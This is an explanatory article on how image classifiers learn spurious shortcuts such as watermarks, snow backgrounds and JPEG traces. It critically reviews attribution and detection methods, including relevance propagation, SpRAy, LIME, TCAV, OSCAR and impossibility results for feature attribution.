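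Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The Fisher-vector model has separate numbers for each part of the picture, so it can easily give one corner a large weight. The network had already learned from ImageNet, which is larger and more varied and includes zebras and sorrel horses. They did not test these explanations separately. Neural networks can still learn to rely on such tags. A ResNet-50, for example, learned to associate a watermark with cartons.

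The Fisher-vector model also relied on context for other classes. It recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture, and a boat that hid some of the water counted as evidence against "boat". It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

### Dividing a score among the pixels

The maps came from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which divides the score for a class among the pixels of the picture. It starts with the score at the output and works backwards through the layers. At each step, a unit's relevance goes to the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

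Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit *j*, and zᵢⱼ is what unit *i* contributes to unit *j*, usually its activation times a weight. The fractions for each unit *j* add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score. This is the method's *conservation rule*.

Suppose a tiny network has three inputs (tag, horse and grass) and two units in the middle. The first unit receives 3 from the tag and 1 from the horse, so its value is 4. The second receives 1 from the horse and 1 from the grass, so its value is 2. The output multiplies the first unit by 2 and the second by 1, then adds the results to give a "horse" score of 8 + 2 = 10.

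The backward pass gives the first unit a relevance of 8 and the second a relevance of 2. The first unit's 8 divides 3 to 1 between the tag and the horse, giving them 6 and 2. The second unit's 2 divides equally between the horse and the grass. In total, the tag has 6, the horse 3 and the grass 1, which add up to 10.

Conservation alone does not guarantee a sensible map, because assigning all 10 points to the grass would also satisfy it. The method also needs a rule for dividing the points, and the available rules differ in how they treat negative contributions. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different rules for the two classifiers. For the Fisher-vector model, they had to spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which made its maps coarser.

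A pixel's relevance can also differ greatly from the model's reliance on it. In max-pooling layers, the researchers passed all the relevance to the unit with the largest value. If the two largest values are 6 and 5.9, the first unit gets all the relevance, but erasing the part of the picture behind it would lower the maximum by only 0.1, because the second value would take its place. So the edited pictures are stronger evidence about the tag than the maps.

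### Grouping the maps of a whole dataset

Checking maps one by one is slow, and a small sample may not include the pictures that contain the shortcut. In the same paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps before a person looks at them:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
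3. Link each map to the few others that resemble it most.
4. Look for groups of maps that have many links to each other and few to the rest.
5. Inspect the maps and pictures in each group by eye.

To count the groups, the method writes the links between maps as a matrix. In the simplest version, each map's number of links goes on the diagonal, and every linked pair gets a −1. The method then calculates the matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how well the maps are connected. If four maps form two separate pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros mean there are two groups. A link between the pairs with a tenth of the normal strength would raise the second zero to about 0.1. Real groups usually have some links between them, so the researchers look for a few values near zero followed by a jump.

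The Fisher-vector model's horse maps formed four groups. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding competitions. In the other two it was on the source tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The tag probably produced two groups because SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, and the tag covers different cells in the two formats. A cue that appeared in a different place in every picture might not form a group. The network's horse maps formed a single group.

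SpRAy found a shortcut in the network's aeroplane maps that the researchers had missed when they checked the maps for all 20 classes by hand. In one small group of aeroplane maps, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network needs square pictures, so the researchers' software had padded wide ones by repeating the outermost pixels. When an aeroplane is in the sky, this adds plain blue strips.

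To find out which property of the strips mattered, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled them in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, a random plain colour lowered it less, and sky blue lowered it far less than either. In pictures without aeroplanes, strips of a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network was therefore responding to plain, sky-like areas above and below the scene, though it still seemed to recognise most aeroplanes mainly by the aircraft itself.

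Maps can also help rule out a suspected cue. The network recognised horses better in pictures with hurdles, but its maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdles. Many of these pictures showed the horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network may have done better on them because it was good at recognising that pose. Erasing the hurdles would have tested more directly whether the network relied on them.

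### Huskies, wolves and snow

Relevance propagation needs access to the inside of a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that needs only the model's answers. It first cuts the picture into segments, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the picture with a random selection of segments painted grey, and records the model's probability for the class in each copy. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts these probabilities from which segments are visible. The fit minimises

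Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f(z) is the original model's probability for an altered picture *z*, and g(z′) is the linear model's prediction from its list *z′* of visible segments. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original picture. To keep the explanation short, LIME allows only a limited number of segments, such as ten, to have a weight in the linear model.

Suppose a photograph has only two segments, an animal and some snow. The probability of "wolf" is 0.9 when both are visible, 0.8 with only the snow, 0.2 with only the animal and 0.1 with neither. The linear model fits these four numbers exactly if it starts at 0.1 and adds 0.7 for the snow and 0.1 for the animal. LIME would therefore highlight the snow.

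This has the advantage over relevance propagation of being an experiment on the model, but no training picture contains grey segments. Covering part of a picture can itself push a network towards a label, as the garden spider photograph showed. The linear model may also fit badly, for instance if either of two segments is enough for a high probability. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can measure the fit and report it with the explanation.

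Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background, to test whether explanations help people notice a bad model. They selected 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

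The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right, but it called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

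| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least seven students therefore stopped trusting the classifier, and at least thirteen mentioned the background for the first time. The actual numbers may be slightly higher, because Ribeiro and colleagues report only totals, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out.

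The explanations probably caused much of this change, but no comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing the explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, since twelve had noticed it on the first. The task was also easy for a map, because there was a single cue that covers a clear area and has a familiar name. A controlled test is needed to show whether people can find a cue they do not suspect.

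### A place, not a property

LIME's map of a husky in the snow shows where the evidence was, but not which property of the snow mattered. It could have been the whiteness, the smooth texture or the contrast with the animal. Ribeiro and colleagues' description of the rule, "snow (or light background at the bottom)", doesn't settle this, and their study counted an answer as correct even if it mentioned only the background. One could test brightness and texture separately by darkening the snow, which would keep much of its texture, or by replacing it with pale sand, which would keep most of its brightness.

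If the classifier responds to whiteness rather than to snow, adding training pictures of huskies in snow might reduce its errors on snow but not on white sand or a pale studio floor.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, give an example where the highlighted location alone would be misleading. They trained a network to recognise whether people in photographs were smiling, and added a watermark to the corner of every picture, usually bold if the person was smiling and faint if not. Because every picture had a watermark, only its boldness helped to predict the label. The relevance maps highlighted the corner, which a viewer might take to mean that the network relied on the watermark's presence. A careful viewer could find the actual cue by comparing maps. In one picture of a person who wasn't smiling, for example, a bold watermark counted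 as evidence against the correct label.

It is unclear which property of the source tag the Fisher-vector model used. The model worked from greyscale pictures, so it could not have used the tag's colour. It might have responded to the shapes of the letters, their spacing or a row of sharp edges. Pasting in tags with different words would help to decide between these, but Lapuschkin and colleagues describe edits only with the original kind of tag.

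LIME's explanations have less of this problem with text. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject. The word occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

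A word is the same item in every message, so Ribeiro and colleagues could add up its importance over the whole collection. They used these totals to choose a small set of messages that together covered the classifier's most important words. They could not do the same for photographs, because the twelfth segment of one picture does not correspond to the twelfth segment of another. They suggested comparing segments by colour or other features, but left this for later work.

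### When the cue is everywhere

Some cues are spread across the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone. Greying out a few segments leaves the tone visible in the rest, so LIME cannot explain the label by the presence or absence of segments.

Methods that divide the score among parts of the picture also make a cue that covers the whole picture hard to see on the map. Suppose a picture has 50 equal segments. Its sepia tone adds 5 points to the score for "retro", spread evenly, and an old car's headlamp adds 1 point in a single segment. The headlamp's segment then gets 1.1 points, and each of the others gets 0.1. The map shows the headlamp as a bright spot on a faint, even background, although the tone contributed five times as much to the score.

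Because of the conservation rule, adding up the scores would show that the 49 faint segments contribute 4.9 of the 6 points. The headlamp therefore couldn't be the main reason, but the total wouldn't show that the tone is. Much of the hospital cue in chest X-rays was similarly spread across the whole image, in its brightness and fine texture.

Delzer and Bender note that a cue is especially hard to judge from a map when it overlaps with another cue, as a colour cast does with background texture. They recommend applying SpRAy to relevance scores from a deeper layer, where different units may respond to the two cues. Pictures in which the colour cast mattered can then form their own group even if their pixel maps look like those of other pictures. But people can't make sense of deep-layer relevance scores displayed as images, so someone still has to guess what the pictures in the group have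 in common.

### Testing for a cue that people cannot see

Doctors generally cannot tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but neural networks can. If a network that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease uses sex as a shortcut, a person looking at its attribution maps would have little chance of noticing. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes OSCAR, a statistical test for such shortcuts.

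The test uses three networks. In one experiment, the network being examined had learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs of faces. Almost all the blond people were women and almost all the others were men, except for 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. A second network learned the same task from photographs with a much more even mix of hair colour and gender. A third learned to recognise gender.

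OSCAR divides each test picture into small squares and ranks them by their average attribution score. It then takes the median rank of each square across all test pictures, which gives one list of ranks per network. Next, it subtracts whatever the balanced network's list can predict from the lists of the examined network and the gender network, and calculates the correlation between the remainders. For example, the squares around the chin might rank low for the balanced network because they contain no hair. If they rank higher than predicted for both of the other networks, the correlation rises.

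With the skewed training data, the correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.89 for brain scans, and 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the possible shortcut was the patient's sex. When Achara and colleagues increased the exceptions to 40 per cent of the training pictures, the correlation fell below zero for faces and to around zero for X-rays.

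However, a decoder could recover gender from the face network's activations about equally well whether the training data were skewed (an AUC of 0.982) or balanced (0.972).

The fall in the correlations is more convincing than the individual values. Achara and colleagues calculate statistical significance by shuffling the squares, which treats them as independent. But for a ResNet-50, their attribution method gives only a 7 by 7 grid, which they stretch over 196 or more squares. Neighbouring squares are bound to get similar ranks, so the results probably look more significant than they are. The test also compares only locations, so the two lists would still agree if one network used the hair's colour and the gender network used its length.

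The researchers used the results to reduce the shortcut without retraining. They weakened the network's features in regions it shared with the gender network and strengthened them in regions it shared with the balanced one. On faces, a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8 to 74.8 per cent, while maps with their values moved to the wrong places left it at 21.1 per cent on average. On X-rays, it rose only from 25.9 to 30.3 per cent, and another network's fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the fluid appears in different places in different patients, so one map cannot fit them all. A cue spread over the chest would also be hard to weaken by location.

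OSCAR can measure a shortcut that people can't see, but only if someone has first named the cue and labelled pictures for it, so it would not have found the blue strips around the aeroplanes. It also needs pictures that line up, such as cropped faces, so that the same square shows roughly the same part of the subject in every picture.

### Several patterns in one dataset

An average over all pictures can hide a shortcut that affects only some of them. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore apply the same comparison of three networks to each picture separately. This gives two maps per picture, one of regions tied to the suspected shortcut and one of regions tied to the task. They then sort the pictures into eight recurring patterns, and a picture can partly belong to several.

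One pattern among the faces closely matched a group that the network handled badly. Of the pattern's ten most typical pictures, nine showed men and eight showed blond people, and the network got nine wrong. The patterns also helped to find errors in new pictures. When the researchers ranked the new pictures by the error rate of the pattern each belonged to, the top fifth contained considerably more than a fifth of all errors.

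Achara and colleagues checked whether the maps had found regions that matter by covering an eighth of each picture. The table shows the change in a ResNet's accuracy, in percentage points, when they chose the covered regions from the maps for each pattern or at random.

| Pictures | Task regions covered | Shortcut regions covered | Random regions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | −26.5 | +1.3 | −8.7 |
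| Chest X-rays | −4.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Tissue samples | −6.2 | −4.1 | −5.9 |

For Waterbirds, the task regions were mostly in the centre, where the bird usually is, and covering them lowered accuracy by far the most. Covering the shortcut regions slightly raised average accuracy but did not reduce the gap between the best and worst groups. This is not surprising, because the background fills most of the picture and covering an eighth of the frame leaves plenty of it visible.

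The choice of region made much less difference for the tissue samples. The suspected shortcut was the medical centre, which a network can probably recognise from the stain or scanner in any part of the image. Achara and colleagues agree that such cues are hard to isolate by location.

Changing the features inside the network worked better than covering the picture. In a vision transformer for chest X-rays, weakening shortcut regions and strengthening task regions reduced the gap between the best and worst groups from 36.9 to about 24 percentage points, but for tissue samples only from 31.6 to about 28.5.

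### Few pictures and few exceptions

Delzer and Bender tested several methods for correcting shortcuts under harder conditions, with little data and very few pictures that went against the shortcut. They also tried using SpRAy to produce the cue labels that many of these methods need, by labelling whole groups of maps at a time.

SpRAy worked poorly when the cue was complex or the exceptions were very rare. The second problem may be hard to avoid, since a few unusual maps can easily be grouped with more common ones. It also made a method's settings hard to choose, because the pictures set aside for this contained too few exceptions to show reliably whether a correction had worked.

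Methods that used explanations of the model generally did better than methods that did not, such as group DRO and retraining the last layer. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which doesn't use attribution maps. It alters pictures just enough to change the classifier's prediction, then adds them to the training data. An altered picture can also show which property the classifier uses. If it labels a husky "wolf" when the grass is turned white but keeps its texture, it is responding to the colour and does not need the texture of snow.

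## A blind test: can people find a cue they do not suspect?

Most successes claimed for attribution maps come from pictures that contain the cue. A map can highlight a source tag only if the picture has one, and the students who noticed the snow were looking at animals in snow. Someone checking an unfamiliar model may not know which pictures to examine. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations still help in that situation. Their example is an engineer who receives a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

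### Planting the cue

The researchers used knee X-rays, photographs of ten dog breeds, and children's hand X-rays to be sorted into five age groups. In each collection, they altered the training pictures of one class by adding a tag with the letters "MGH", adding a striped pattern, or blurring the background. For the hand X-rays, the altered class was "pre-puberty". They then trained small convolutional networks and ResNet-50s on the altered collections.

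The researchers know which cue a network relies on only if the network has learned to use the one they planted. They checked this with a *spurious score*. They took pictures that had no cue and that the network did not assign to the altered class, added the cue, and measured the share that switched to that class. If 180 of 200 pictures switch, the score is 0.9. They called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. The score measures reliance directly because only the cue changes in each picture.

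### Three measures

Adebayo and colleagues then made attribution maps for both kinds of network and compared them using SSIM, a score for how alike two images look, where 1 means identical. They defined three measures:

- *Finding a known cue.* They compare the faulty network's map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- *Noticing trouble without the cue.* They compare the faulty and normal networks' maps of the same untagged picture. A high score is bad, because the faulty network's map then looks just like a healthy one.
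- *False alarms.* They compare the two networks' maps of the same tagged picture. A high score is bad here too, because the normal network then seems to use the tag as well. In a variant, they compare the normal network's map with the ideal tag-only map.

They tested four ways of making maps. The plain gradient shows how much the class score changes when each pixel changes very slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the picture. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the picture. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network. These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays:

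| Method | Known cue | No cue | False alarm | False alarm, tag-only map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The first column suggests that the maps point to a tag when the picture contains one. This is less useful than it could be because, as the last column shows, the maps of a network that ignores the tag also resemble the tag-only map to a fair degree. The problem was worse for dog breeds. With the plain gradient, the normal network's maps resembled the tag-only map slightly more (0.76) than the faulty network's did (0.71), so someone who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which network they had.

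### Do the numbers on cue-free pictures support the conclusion?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, but the "no cue" column supports this for only one of the four methods. The first three methods have SSIM scores between 0.35 and 0.39, and by the paper's own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity. For these methods, the two networks' maps of untagged X-rays therefore looked quite different. By this measure, a user might notice the difference, and it should be a reason for concern.

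Guided backpropagation, at 0.75, fits the conclusion better. But earlier research had found that these maps hardly depend on a network's upper layers, so they may look alike whatever the networks have learned.

The low scores don't show that the maps would have helped, either. Two normal networks that start training from different random weights may also produce quite different maps. Adebayo and colleagues could have measured this, since they trained five networks of each kind, but they don't report the comparison. An engineer with one suspect network has no normal counterpart to compare it with. And a difference between two maps of an untagged hand might not lead anyone to suspect a tag.

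The results for the blurred background also cast doubt on the measure. The first three methods scored only 0.24 to 0.29 on pictures without the cue, so the blur should have been easier to notice than the tag. Yet with the blur present, all four methods scored only 0.13 to 0.21 for finding it. (An appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison, so even this result is uncertain.)

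In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested the measures on ideal maps, which highlight exactly what a network uses, and on maps of random noise. On pictures without the cue, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996. For finding a known cue, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. The measures are hard to interpret because they barely separate a perfect explanation from noise. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two images of random noise have an SSIM near zero, so the score probably depends heavily on how the maps are scaled.

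Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human viewer with a second classifier, which predicted from a single map whether it came from a faulty network. They planted a square, a stripe or noise in images of simple computer-drawn shapes. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks, then trained the classifier on maps from 70 of each and tested it on maps from the rest. Random guessing would be right half the time.

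On one of the two collections, the classifier correctly labelled 98.7 to 100 per cent of maps made with integrated gradients. It did almost as well on maps of pictures without the cue, from classes the cue had never accompanied, even though the researchers could see nothing suspicious in those maps. On the other collection, it correctly labelled 59 to 69 per cent of maps of such pictures.

So the maps can contain evidence of a fault that people don't see. But this classifier had already been trained on 70 networks with exactly the same fault, an advantage the engineer lacks. It might also have detected some other effect of training on altered pictures. To use this method on a new model, someone would have to guess the cue and train a set of faulty networks with it.

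### Scores for named concepts

Adebayo and colleagues also tested *TCAV* (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how a class score responds to a concept the user chooses. To test for a hospital tag, the user collects pictures with and without tags. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets using the network's activations at one layer. Its weights form the *concept vector*, the direction in which activations move when a tag is present.

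TCAV then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the class score for a given picture. Suppose the layer has only two units and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). If the "pre-puberty" score rises by 2 for each unit of the first activation and by 1 for each unit of the second, a step along the vector changes the score at a rate of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If the rates are 1 and −2 instead, the result is −1, and the concept lowers the score. The usual TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which the result is positive. Because an arbitrary direction can also give a high TCAV score, Adebayo and colleagues trained the linear classifier 100 times and tested whether the result was statistically significant.

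When the researchers tested for the tag or the stripe by name, TCAV detected the faulty networks' reliance on it, but it had trouble with the blur even when they tested for it by name. They also scored six ordinary concepts for the hand X-rays: three groups of finger joints, the two bones of the forearm, and the wrist. These scores did not differ significantly between faulty and normal networks, so a doctor who checked only anatomical concepts would have had no warning. A non-significant result doesn't prove the scores were the same, but there is no obvious reason why a hidden tag should change the score for the wrist.

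A program could propose the concepts instead. Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, which divides images into segments and treats recurring segments as concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for the stripe or the blur.

The third kind of explanation ranks the training pictures by their influence on the network's loss for a given test picture. When the test picture had a tag, more tagged pictures appeared at the top of the ranking, but someone has to choose a tagged test picture first to see this. A common check on such rankings measures the share of top training pictures that belong to the test picture's class. This share rose for the faulty networks, which made them look better. All the tagged training pictures came from one class, so a network that groups pictures by their tags can seem to have learned the class well.

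### Two hundred participants

Similarity scores can't show what people would do, so Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and about a quarter had no familiarity with the subject. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures, or only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

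| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, faulty model | Informed, normal model | Informed, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led uninformed participants to reject the faulty model conclusively. Among informed participants, only those with TCAV scores rejected it, with a median of 2. Knowing about the cue was therefore not enough for participants with maps, even though the maps had highlighted a known tag reasonably well.

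The explanations may still have had some effect on uninformed participants. Those who saw maps or TCAV scores gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 4 from participants who saw only predictions. The paper reports these differences as statistically significant. A rating of 3 might prompt an engineer to investigate, but it would not stop a hospital from buying the system. Influential pictures lowered the normal model's rating as much as the faulty model's, so they seem to have caused doubt about both.

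Small differences in the table should be read with caution. For example, informed participants who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a higher median than the normal one, for no good reason. The study also measures whether people recommend a model, and someone can notice a strange cue but still recommend a model that seems accurate. However, the study has the comparison group that the husky experiment lacked, and its result is less encouraging than that experiment's.

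### What an attribution cannot guarantee

The problem might lie with the viewers or with poor maps. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for some questions, a whole family of attribution methods cannot guarantee a correct answer however carefully someone reads the result. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on some baseline, such as a black image.
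- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP both have these properties. For a pneumonia risk score without heat maps, they would give each feature exactly the points from its own graph, relative to the baseline. Problems arise when someone uses the attribution to predict the effect of a small change in a feature.

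Suppose a model's score depends on the brightness of a single watermark pixel. The pixel's value in the picture is 6, and the baseline is black, with a value of 0. With only one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal the score at 6 minus the score at 0. Here are three possible models:

| Model | Score between 0 and 3 | Score above 3 | Attribution at 6 | Effect of brightening the pixel by 1 |
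|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rises by 2 per unit | stays flat | 6 | 0 |
| B | rises by 1 per unit | rises by 1 per unit | 6 | +1 |
| C | falls by 1 per unit | rises by 1 per unit | 0 | +1 |

A and B have the same attribution, but only B responds to a small change. C responds exactly as B does, yet its attribution is zero. The attribution depends on everything between the baseline and the picture, while the question is only about small changes to the picture.

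The theorem turns this into a statement about error rates. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether a model responds to small changes in a feature. Their *sensitivity* is the chance of catching a model that does respond, and their *specificity* is the chance of clearing one that doesn't, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignores the attribution and answers "it responds" at random 70 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. This already reaches the limit of what any way of reading the attribution can guarantee.

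The proof requires two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes in question. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the picture with a few straight-line pieces elsewhere, as networks of reasonable size can. Linear models don't meet the second assumption, and these attributions are reliable for them.

The first assumption matters for shortcuts because people who look for them often want to know what would happen if the tag disappeared, and painting it black may take its pixels all the way to the baseline. The theorem doesn't cover a change that large, so it alone doesn't prove that a map will miss a tag. The maps may still be unreliable for such changes, because pixels can act together.

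The result also describes a worst case, which trained networks might not reach. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of three small image collections and changed single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range. All the methods they tried, including the plain gradient and LIME, did about as well as guessing at identifying which pixels mattered. On tabular data, the gradient and LIME sometimes did much better. A tag covers many pixels, so it may be easier to find than the single pixels in this test.

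Two approaches escape the theorem for networks. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient gives the right answer, almost by definition. For larger ones, a researcher can alter the feature repeatedly and record the output. If the output can't change faster than *L* times the change in the feature, the chance of detecting an effect of at least ε within a range δ after *n* random trials is

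1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials on one pixel detect the effect 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). For a watermark of ten pixels that can vary independently, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate over 90 per cent takes about 20,000 trials. A computer can run that many, but someone has to specify which ten pixels to change.

### Newer methods that need less suspicion

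Three newer methods require the viewer to do different things. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces a prediction back to regions of particular training pictures. It scores how similarly a training picture and a test picture would change the network's weights during training, then maps how that score changes with each pixel of the training picture.

In a simple example, the correct answer is the sum of two features, but only one training point has a nonzero value for the second. For a test point where only the second feature is nonzero, the method gives all the credit to that feature of that training point. In a test with photographs, the method's map of a training picture of a person with a dog highlighted the person for one test picture and the dog for another.

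Bacha and George report that their maps reveal shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary attribution methods miss. This could help someone who doesn't suspect a cue, because they can start from one of the network's mistakes. If the network wrongly calls a picture "pre-puberty" and the maps of several influential training pictures all highlight the same corner, the tag there is easy to notice. But the mistake has to involve the cue, and the user needs the training pictures, which companies often don't release.

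*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) works without the training data or access to the inside of the model. A language model writes a short description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier returns its probability for the chosen class. The program compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones and tells the language model, in words, whether its descriptions are improving and how much to change the next one. After many rounds, the program lists the words from the highest-scoring descriptions.

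For a Waterbirds classifier, such a list might include "ocean" or "forest", which would name the cue without the user having suggested it. Carnemolla and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, ImageNet and photographs of faces. They report that it is competitive with methods that use the model's internals, and that people found its descriptions accurate and meaningful.

A high score shows that a whole description is enough to trigger the class, but not which of its words the classifier needs. The language model may add "lake" to a description of a duck because ducks and lakes often appear together, so testing whether the lake matters requires an image of the duck without it. The search also can't identify a cue that the generator doesn't draw or that has no common name.

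*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) requires users to name the concepts, but lets them test many with little effort. For each concept, a model trained on pictures and text selects 50 pictures that show it and locates it in each. The program then hides that region and records how far the classifier's probability falls. Tokas and colleagues also used the method to test 79 kinds of object on ten captioning models. Ties were among the 20 objects that pushed captions most towards male words in nine of the models, and cakes were among the 20 that pushed them most towards female words in seven.

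Scoring a long list of concepts partly removes the need to suspect a particular cue, provided the scores are accurate. Tokas and colleagues compared their scores with reference scores obtained by hiding regions that people or a segmentation program had outlined. For a ResNet-18 on faces, the rank correlation was 0.615, compared with 0.319 for TCAV. On everyday scenes it was 0.315, compared with 0.030. Both the method and the reference work by hiding regions, which could favour the method, so they ran a separate experiment to address this. With a correlation of about 0.3, the method could still easily miss a cue. The patches that hide a concept can also mislead a classifier, as they did with the garden spider. A property such as lighting can't be hidden this way, because it isn't confined to one region of the image.

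### A cue that nobody can see

Every camera and program that saves a photograph leaves slight traces in the pixels. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in the outputs of 47 *encoders*, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They trained linear classifiers to predict the camera and file settings from those numbers. With the best CLIP-type encoders, the classifiers were more than 80 per cent accurate at identifying which of six levels of JPEG compression had been applied.

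Testing for traces of the camera's maker is harder, because people may photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues therefore hid the central 95 per cent of each picture, which left the encoders unable to recognise the subject. Predictions of the maker based on each CLIP-type encoder were still more than 20 per cent accurate, and for some encoders more than 30 per cent, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Like the scanner cues in X-rays, the trace can be detected without any particular object being visible.

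In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked why networks learn these traces. They suspected that the traces help predict labels, because people photograph and save different subjects in different ways. Pictures of football, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

To test this, they planted an invisible cue in ImageNet. They defined 22 JPEG settings, all of fairly high quality, and randomly assigned one to each class. They then saved a chosen share of each class's pictures with the class's own setting and the rest with random settings, and trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures. As the share rose, the network encoded the JPEG setting more strongly. Accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link between class and setting, but fell on the original test pictures when the link was strong. When every training picture was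 saved with its class's setting, the network's features for two example classes separated by JPEG setting, and the classes themselves were almost completely mixed.

The artificial cohorts of chest X-rays had shown much the same pattern. Here, people could have looked at the training pictures for a long time without noticing anything.

The planted link is much stronger than any natural one. In the original ImageNet, Cramér's V between JPEG settings and labels was only 0.047, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Stojnić and colleagues therefore also measured how far the traces distract an ordinary network. They classified each test picture by its most similar training pictures, once when the training pictures of the correct class shared its JPEG setting and once when those of the wrong classes did. The difference in accuracy is the "JPEG distraction" below. For cameras,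 the task was to find another photograph of the same scene, with the wrong answers taken with either the same type of camera or a different type.

| ResNet-50 | JPEG level named correctly (chance 17%) | Camera maker named correctly (chance 11%) | JPEG distraction, points | Camera distraction, points | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.3% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
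| Extra blurring and colour changes in training | 30.7% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Corrective layer added afterwards | 31.2% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

The ordinary network clearly encodes the traces but doesn't rely on them much. Even when the JPEG settings were arranged to mislead it as much as possible, its accuracy was only 2.7 points lower than when they were arranged to help. CLIP-type encoders were more sensitive.

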